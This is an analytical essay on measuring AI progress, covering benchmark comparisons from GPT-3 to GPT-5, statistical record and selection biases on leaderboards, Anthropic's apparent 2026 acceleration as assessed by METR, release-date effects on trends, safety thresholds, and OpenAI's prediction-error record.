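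In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his New Yorker article, Newport attributes the breakthroughs of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, in which OpenAI trained ever larger models on ever more text. He writes that pretraining brought smaller gains after GPT-4, so companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compares this to tuning a car instead of building a better one.

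In *GPT-5*, Marcus called the model "barely better" than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, and noted that it did worse on ARC-AGI-2. He took this as further evidence that scaling up language models would not lead to general intelligence.

Others considered GPT-5 an ordinary release. The Center for AI Safety agreed that it was not a step change over recent models, but said nobody should have expected one. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found the model roughly level with rivals on several tests and in line with the trend on FrontierMath.

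The launch also went badly. GPT-5 was a family of systems with a router, software that chose a model for each request. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router failed right away, and OpenAI had to give paying users their old models back.

### Comparing the two jumps

New Scientist compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its reporter told Obsolete that he had in mind MMLU and HumanEval, a programming test. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 gained only a few more points. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67%, and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

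Both tests were close to saturation. After GPT-4, only 14 points remained on MMLU, so GPT-5 could not repeat GPT-4's 42-point gain. On HumanEval, GPT-4 eliminated 67% of GPT-3's failures and GPT-5 eliminated 80% of GPT-4's, so GPT-5 was the larger improvement by that measure.

It is just as easy to choose tests that make GPT-5 look impressive. Obsolete cites SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 65%. Epoch AI made its own comparison by looking for well-known tests from each period, especially ones on which the earlier model had struggled, a method it calls naive. It found dramatic gains in both periods, but this selection favors large gains because scores that start near zero have little room to fall.

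A fairer comparison needs a measure that covers all three models. The table gives three.

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, original units | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| METR's time horizon, first suite | 36 times longer | 25 times longer |
| METR's time horizon, TH1.1 | 23 times longer | 61 times longer |

The first row comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though its figures give a ratio of 1.6. In the second row, which Epoch AI reports, the earlier jump is larger. But the later jump took 29 months, compared with 34 for the earlier one. The horizon doubled about every 6.2 months during the later jump and every 6.6 months during the earlier one, so growth was slightly faster during the smaller jump.

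The third row uses METR's revised values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and its old value of nine seconds for GPT-3. Revising the task suite was enough to change which jump was larger.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests two reasons why many people were less impressed by the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. One is that many more notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The other is that the paper's estimate may be wrong, because it relies on only a handful of models from before 2023.

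The second reason has some force, because the paper's GPT-3 is text-davinci-001, a later, instruction-following version that Obsolete dates to 2021. The original 2020 model was probably weaker, and if it was weaker by 0.38 units, the two jumps were equal. The ratio also depends on a unit of the ECI meaning the same at both ends of the scale. We can reasonably conclude that both jumps were large, but we can't tell which was larger.

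### Version numbers are not units

The intermediate releases explain much of the disappointment. These are the paper's estimates for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Date | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 1.76 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.08 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.61 |

GPT-5 was 0.99 units above GPT-4 but only 0.13 above o3, so about 87% of the improvement had already reached users under other names. The names also don't follow the order of capability, since GPT-4.5 came out after o1 and scored lower.

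Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing reasons. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) says that many people had expected GPT-5 in 2024, and that OpenAI apparently thought none of the models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 deserved the name. Obsolete points out that OpenAI could have given o3 that name when it announced the model in December 2024. The "jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5" would then have been a different size, even though the models were the same.

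Later scores are no more regular. In Epoch AI's table from July 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 0.2 points below GPT-5 on the public ECI scale, while GPT-5.2, released four weeks after GPT-5.1, scores 3.9 points above it.

The same table shows continued gains after the supposed stall. GPT-5 scored 150.0, 2.9 points more than o3 had scored 16 weeks earlier. The expected gain was 4.3 points at the pace Epoch AI later measured for reasoning models, 14 points a year. GPT-5 fell short of that by less than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.5 reached 158.6 in April 2026, a gain of 8.6 points in eight and a half months, or about 12 a year. Marcus had noted that GPT-5 lost to Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2. Less than a year later, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on that benchmark.

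Measured capability did not stall, but this does not refute everything the critics said. Newport also argued that the new gains were narrower, and quoted Marcus as saying that he did not hear many companies call 2025's models much more useful than 2024's. An index built largely from programming, mathematics and reasoning tests can't settle these points. It also can't show whether scaling alone would have been enough, because developers were changing their training methods too.

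### Why new leaders now win by less

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives figures from July 2026 for how long each model led the ECI. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months.

When new leading models come out more often, each one looks less impressive, even if the pace of progress stays the same. Suppose capability rises by 13 points a year. A model released a year after the previous leader beats it by 13 points, but one released after seven weeks beats it by less than two. People who compare each release with the best existing model will see smaller gains and may conclude that progress is slowing.

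The actual steps were about that small, averaging about two points per change of lead. Claude 3 Opus scored about 126.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in July 2026, scored 161.3. The average is approximate because the two scores come from different editions of the index.

The Decoder notes that GPT-4's long lead can mean two things: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, and competition has since become much fiercer. The length of a lead depends on how far ahead a model starts and how many rivals are chasing it, as well as on how fast the field is moving.

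### How a running record overstates the frontier

A lead of two points may also be partly luck. A running record favours models whose scores contain a lucky error.

Suppose that *N* models have exactly the same true capability μ, and that each score contains an independent, bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a single error is below *z* standard deviations. All *N* errors are below *z* with probability Φ(*z*)^*N*. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, and its average is

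$$E_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the bell curve. The expected record is μ + *E*_N σ.

| Number of equal models | Expected record above the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 σ |
| 5 | 1.16 σ |
| 10 | 1.54 σ |
| 20 | 1.87 σ |
| 27 | 2.00 σ |

On a test of 500 questions, the measured score of a model with a true score of 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The best of five such models will score 72.4% on average, and the best of 20 will score 73.8%. A chart of the highest score so far would appear to show progress as more models were tested, even though no model was better than any other.

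In reality, models improve, so old ones drop out of contention. The error in the record then depends on how many nearly equal models compete at the top at any one time. If that number stays the same, the record is too high by a constant amount but rises at the right rate. While the number is growing, the record rises too fast.

To estimate the size of this effect on the ECI, suppose that GPT-4 had no close rival in 2023 and that ten models were nearly tied in 2026. The record would have gained 1.54 standard deviations from luck alone. The interval for o3 implies a standard deviation of about one point in one edition of the index and 2.6 points in the July 2026 edition. Luck would therefore account for 1.5 to 4 points of the total rise of 35. That is too little to explain the trend, but it is as large as the typical margin by which a new model takes the lead.

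Real differences between models reduce the problem, because the top scorer among 20 models that really differ is usually better than average. If real ability and measurement error vary equally across models, half of the top scorer's margin over the average should disappear on a retest with fresh questions. Retesting each new top scorer is therefore a simple remedy.

### Choosing the best of 27

The same bias can arise inside one company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model similar to the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into scores.

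"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

To see how much luck could raise a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

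The site's operator rejected the criticism. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is noise. It adds that any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that larger companies submit more because they develop more models. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operator also defended private testing as a way to find the version users like best.

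LMArena is right about the noise, but a developer can exploit it by choosing the best of many scores. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points too high, enough to gain several places. Singh and colleagues report larger gains from simulations, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 variants in another. Gains that large require variants that differ in actual quality.

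The operator's other argument has some merit when variants differ. Choosing the best one is then normal product development, and its score is partly deserved, provided that the company releases the version it tested. Arena, as the site is now called, requires developers to confirm this in writing under a policy updated in April 2026. If the released model is different, the site removes the score until it has retested the model. This rule links each score to a real product, but it does not correct for the number of variants the developer tested.

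Developers can also cherry-pick the benchmark results they announce. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and reduces the bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable to the developer.

### One model, many scores

Even without private variants, a single model can have a wide range of scores. Developers now let users choose an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. The average cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04.

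That 23-point range is almost twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scores 11 points below Kimi and one point below Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort.

The best model therefore depends on the budget. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at maximum effort and costs $1.27 per task. With no limit on spending, Opus 5.5 scores three points higher. For a user who can spend about a dollar per task, Sol at maximum effort beats Opus 5.5 at low effort by 20 points.

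The choice of setting also matters more than it used to. Between versions 4.3 and 5 of the index, the range for Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 points to 29, and the range for GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 to 20. Part of this growth may come from the change of tests, as with comparisons between models.

GPT-5 had the same problem at its launch. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, observed that it ranked first on Artificial Analysis at high effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because GPT-5's router chose between these settings, users who thought they were judging one model could get either, sometimes within a single conversation.

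Most charts of the frontier show only the highest setting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also keeps the best result when a model has several scores on the same benchmark. This is a sensible way to estimate what a model can do, but it adds another small record bias, since a model tested in more ways has more chances of a lucky score.

### Which models have data at all

Many models never appear on the charts because nobody has measured them in the relevant way. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of training compute, the computation used to train the model.

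The gaps follow a clear pattern:

| | Systems | With a compute estimate | With a time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |

None of the audit's closed 2026 systems had a compute estimate. The pattern probably holds beyond Costa's sample, because developers of open models often publish training details, while METR has focused on closed flagship models.

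To tell whether models have improved because of more computation or better methods, an analyst needs both figures for the same models. Seven systems from a few developers are too few to separate the two causes. Filling the gaps with averages would not help, because the values are not missing at random. Developers disclosed more about older closed models, so the analyst would be using those models to guess at newer ones.

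Models can also drop out of the data. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to users, though it listed only 47 as retired. Of the models it had dropped without notice, 64% were open. The ratings of dropped models rest on old comparisons, so they become less reliable as users' prompts and the competing models change.

### When a few flagships are enough

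These gaps matter little for some claims. One model that reliably does a task is enough to show that an available AI system can do it. Similarly, one model crossing a threshold is enough to trigger a safety rule that applies when any model does so. In both cases, a handful of flagships at maximum effort is the right sample, and adding hundreds of weaker models would not change the conclusion. The main risks are that the leader's score was lucky, which retesting can reveal, and that testers have overlooked a stronger model.

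Flagship models are also enough to estimate how fast the best available system is improving, if the tests stay comparable and the number of close competitors is fairly stable. A single pair of releases is a poor basis for this estimate because the result depends heavily on which earlier model one compares the new one with, as it did for GPT-5.

Claims about typical models need a broader sample than flagship releases. Obsolete counted at least 136 models that had overtaken GPT-4 on one composite index by August 2025. A chart of the highest score over time would look the same if only the record-setting models had overtaken GPT-4, but users would have had far less choice.

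The right measure of progress in affordable models is the best score available below a fixed price per task, tracked over time. That score can rise quickly even when the flagships seem to barely improve. According to Obsolete, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5, about an eleventh as much. The price of a finished task may have fallen less, since reasoning models produce more text. For users who need to run a model on their own machines, the frontier is set by open-weight models, which trail the closed flagships.

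An analyst describing the AI that most people use would have to weight each model by its number of users and test it at the settings those users get. When GPT-5 came out, this would have required knowing how often the router sent people to the weaker versions.

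## Anthropic in 2026: what released models leave out of the trend

Charts of flagship releases also leave out unreleased models, which in Anthropic's case changed how people interpreted the trend in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend line of its predecessors on the company's own capability index. One model was not enough to tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster pace. In November, METR, which had access to scores for unreleased models, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

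### One model above the line

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview uses AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the system card, explains that AECI covers about 300 models and combines hundreds of mostly internal tests with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable. Most of the tests are also too easy for Mythos, which makes its score more uncertain.

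To look for acceleration, Anthropic chose an earlier model as a breakpoint, fitted a line on each side of it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. The online guide's overview gives ratios as high as 4.3 for other breakpoints.

The range is so wide because the same jump looks steeper when it is spread over less time. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, put Mythos 5.8 points above a line through the company's eight earlier frontier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was 5.1 months ahead of it. If the model at the breakpoint lies on the line and Mythos came *d* months later, the slope ratio is

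$$1 + \frac{5.1}{d}$$

This gives a ratio of 3.6 with a breakpoint two months before Mythos, 2.3 with one four months before, and 1.4 with one a year before. The lead of about five months describes the jump better than any of these ratios because it doesn't depend on the choice of breakpoint.

Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the line. It was weaker than Mythos and did not move the frontier, so its score does not establish that Anthropic had returned to its old pace. Only a model that beat Mythos could show how fast the frontier was now rising.

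Several commentators doubted there was a break. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointed out that Mythos was a single data point and might owe its score to an unusually large training run. Outside estimates also put Mythos on trend on the public ECI, and Marcus used a chart by Naam to argue the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that Mythos was on trend given its size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break of its own. Anthropic attributed the upward bend to advances by its human researchers, not to AI.

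### Ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws

Mythos drew most attention for its hacking ability. Anthropic considered it dangerous enough to start Project Glasswing, a programme worth more than $100 million in which selected organizations used the model to secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests, and that releasing GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe.

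In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Epoch distinguished between finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend, and well ahead of GPT-5.5, at exploiting flaws.

It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Reports of new flaws rose sharply during Project Glasswing, but so did spending on the search. If spending rises tenfold and the number of flaws found rises eightfold, each dollar finds a fifth fewer flaws. This would not show that the model is worse, because the easiest flaws may already have been found. To measure the model's contribution, testers would need to give old and new models the same budget and software to search.

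The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges (short hacking exercises) and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. It describes Mythos as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

A model can be seven months ahead of trend in one skill and close to trend on a general index, because the index averages over many skills. The cybersecurity results are therefore good evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but weak evidence that AI progress as a whole sped up.

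### METR's look inside the company

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR says they wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research. In the passages of the report that Mowshowitz quotes, the evidence includes scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing power, headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

The main estimate, which uses AECI, is that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the report, which Chan and Huamani quote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

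Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range, which reflects their judgement about all the evidence, is wider than the interval from the fit to AECI scores.

A few unreleased models strongly influence the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022. Models that one company builds within a few months share methods and training data, so these three provide less independent evidence than three models from different developers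 would.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated a ratio of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure of 1.9 to the inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but the added models help distinguish a one-time jump from a faster pace.

If Mythos was a single jump, later record-setting models should stay about 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the pace instead rose to 1.9 times the old 13.6 points a year, the gap should grow by about 6 points in six months, so by October the frontier would be about 12 points above the old line instead of six. Mowshowitz writes that the released models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, but that this explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included.

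As in the debate about 2024, the index's units may not stay the same size. If most tests are too easy for the newest models, a few hard ones determine the later slope. The ratio also depends on the earlier slope, and METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% higher than measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

METR gives further reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration, including AECI's focus on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest much slower gains on messy work, but they include little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published comparable detail. However, METR also notes that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

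### What Anthropic redacted

The original report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. Some of the most important findings did depend on the redacted material.

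Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

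This is a reasonable concern, but it leaves outsiders in a weak position. For example, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR's own view of the bottlenecks had also changed several times during the project. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

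METR is independent in that it takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to models. The evidence is still difficult to interpret, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to fit it together.

### How release dates bend a trend

A chart can date a model by the end of its training, when the company had the capability, or by its release, when customers got it. Suppose a company's best model gains one point a month on some index during the first year and two points a month during the second. In the second year, the company also tests each new model for longer than the last before releasing it.

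| Model | End of training (month) | Score | Delay (months) | Release (month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 106 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 12 | 112 | 1 | 13 |
| D | 16 | 120 | 3 | 19 |
| E | 20 | 128 | 5 | 25 |
| F | 24 | 136 | 7 | 31 |

Measured by training date, the pace of progress doubles after model C. Measured by release date, the 24 points from C to F take 18 months instead of 12, so the pace rises by only a third. In month 24, the best public model is D, which scores 120, while the company already has F, which scores 136. The 16-point gap equals eight months of progress at the new pace measured by training date.

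More generally, if the delay grows by *g* months for every month of training dates, then

$$\text{apparent pace} = \frac{\text{true pace}}{1+g}$$

In the example, the delay grows by six months in a year, so *g* is 0.5 and a true pace of 2 appears as 1.33. If the delay instead shrinks by six months in a year, *g* is −0.5 and steady progress appears twice as fast as it is. A constant delay does not change the slope, but it makes any change of pace appear later.

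If the company instead never releases D, the public record stays at 112 for a year and then jumps to 128 when E comes out. Customers see a stall followed by a breakthrough, although the company made steady progress. A few skipped releases can therefore make a change in the trend's slope look like a sudden jump.

Adding internal models to a chart can introduce a new error if some models are dated by release and others by the end of training. Suppose progress is steady and every model is released six months after it finishes training. One model finishes training in January and comes out in July. Its successor finishes the following January and is still unreleased. If the analyst dates the first by its release and the second by the end of its training, a year of progress appears to take six months. This apparent doubling of the pace is about the size of the effect METR reports. A sound comparison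 dates all models, including the old ones, by the end of their training.

Even the release date can be ambiguous. Mythos Preview went to selected organizations in April, while Fable 5, a model from the same family, came out in June. Dating the jump to June instead of April would cut Mythos's lead over the earlier trend line from about five months to three.

A company can also test many unfinished versions of a model internally and record only the best score, which is biased upward like any running maximum. Doing this only for recent models distorts the trend.

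### From a faster pace to its cause

The slope ratio does not show what caused the change. A company may progress faster because it trains larger models, hires more people, runs more experiments or happens to find better ideas that year. It may also progress faster because AI does part of the research. This cause matters most for safety, because better models could then speed up the development of their successors.

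METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Computing power had been growing all along, so it could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up. Before the study, METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. Something else had to increase a great deal to compensate.

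METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

Staff told METR that people still lead the research and mainly use AI as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. This account is compatible with Anthropic's April explanation that human research caused the bend. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later.

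The evidence for AI's contribution is weaker than the evidence for the faster pace. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company. If half of a project becomes 12 times faster and the other half doesn't change, the project becomes only 1.8 times faster.

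METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and relies on standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. Some of his colleagues dispute the assumptions and the conclusion. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, the amount of work done may have grown much less than eightfold.

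*My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, gives a lower figure. It estimates that AI sped up research engineering by 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and by about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a little later. The effect on overall progress should have been smaller, because engineering is only one part of research. But the estimate predates the models that employees rated most highly, so it doesn't contradict METR's figure for October.

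A more direct test would compare similar research projects with and without AI assistance, or follow teams that got a new internal model at different times. Either approach would still miss some effects, such as competition between teams for the same computing power, but it would depend much less on employees' opinions of their own productivity.

### Safety thresholds that depend on the estimate

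Whether Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.7 or 2 matters in practice because the company's safety policy includes a threshold for acceleration. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, which discusses Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, quotes the policy's definition of that threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The Risk Report found that capabilities were growing faster than linearly but had not reached the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI had made research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it had doubled the speed.

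Today's pace can be compared with the pace before researchers used AI, or with the pace the company would have today if it stopped using AI. On METR's central figures, the first ratio is about 2 and the second about 1.7. The first could be higher, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI during METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The published figures are too imprecise to confirm or rule this out, because a threshold of 2 is well inside both of METR's ranges. McCandlish promised that the company would report on the speed of progress and on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

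METR raised a different problem with such safety cases in its May review, arguing that Anthropic's February report had overlooked that substantial acceleration could come before AI can fully automate research. A rule that applies only once AI can replace researchers would miss a doubling that comes from AI assisting them.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a much higher threshold of at least five times the trend for at least three months. The paper bases this threshold on the rate of progress rather than expected harm because automated research could worsen many different risks. An auditor would choose a measure of progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend.

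On a baseline of 13.6 points a year, the expected gain in three months is 3.4 points. The proposed trigger would require five times that, or 17 points. METR's central estimate of 2 and upper figure of 3 are both well below five times the trend. Mythos would not have triggered the rule either, since the steepest published slope ratio was 4.3.

A high threshold has the advantage that measurement error is unlikely to trigger it. Three months at five times the trend puts the score 13.6 points above the trend, while three months at twice the trend puts it only 3.4 points above. If AECI scores are about as noisy as public ECI scores, which had standard errors between 1 and 2.6 points, the difference between two scores could easily be off by 3.4 points. At twice the trend, a 13.6-point excess takes a full year to build up.

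But the warning comes late. Three months at five times the trend amount to 15 months of ordinary progress before the rule applies. If auditors can see only released models, the warning comes later still. With a seven-month release delay, as for model F in the example, the three-month burst could be over before anyone outside the company had a model to test.

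## OpenAI's prediction-error record, and money as another yardstick

Anthropic and METR measured Anthropic's speed-up with an index built from tests, most of which were too easy for Mythos. OpenAI tracks its models mainly by the error they make when predicting text, a by-product of training. In an essay OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers track this error and agree on limits tied to it. The essay includes OpenAI's record of the error since GPT-3.5.

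### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (word fragments). At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. The *cross-entropy loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to that average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

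Suppose a model gives the next three tokens in a file probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The values of −ln *p* are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

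Pachocki gives three values and the ability that appeared with each. The third column shows the probability that a model typically gave to the right token (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Right token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Major mathematical results |

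A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits in a compressed file. Reducing the prediction error from 0.99 to 0.76 would shrink the compressed file by 23%. Pachocki regards pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as the source of the model's intelligence. On this view, later training and prompting mostly draw out abilities the model already has.

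### A measure that outlasts its tests

Pachocki mainly argues that loss stays informative even as benchmarks are replaced. Running GPT-2 on most of today's tests would make little sense, and models had largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's time by GPT-4. OpenAI has tracked loss throughout.

OpenAI still measures prediction error, but on different data. GPT-2 set its records on older datasets. The current dataset is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data they were trained on. A series going back to 2019 would therefore need a link between datasets, just as a series of test scores needs one between MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

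Another concern, which Mowshowitz mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that the record does not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the same total error would be spread over fewer tokens, and GPT-4's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96 without any change in its predictions. Without a correction, such a switch would make the later models' improvement look smaller than it was.

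Comparing laboratories is harder still, because they use different tokenizers, training data and evaluation sets. Microsoft is the exception so far. It uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its dataset, on which Mowshowitz reports a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that other laboratories might report bits per byte instead:

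$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2 \times \text{average bytes per token}}$$

A loss of 0.76 with four bytes per token equals 0.27 bits per byte. Measuring loss per byte removes the effect of token length, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use. A developer that trained on more code resembling OpenAI's would score better on the current dataset without having a better model in general.

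Even when researchers agree on a mixture of texts, the average loss can hide worse predictions on one kind of text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers commonly report perplexity on a single body of text that mixes many kinds of language, and it introduces a benchmark that covers 546 domains. Suppose a dataset is half code and half prose. If loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8 on code and rises from 2.0 to 2.1 on prose between one model and the next, the average improves from 1.50 to 1.45 even though the new model predicts prose worse. OpenAI's record avoids this ambiguity because it covers only code, but that also means it can't show how well the models predict anything else.

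### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at the same level

The most serious limit, as Pachocki himself states, is that reasoning before answering greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its loss. For example, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was released nearly three years earlier. On the ECI, the two models are about 27 points apart, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses but are more than 20 points apart on the ECI.

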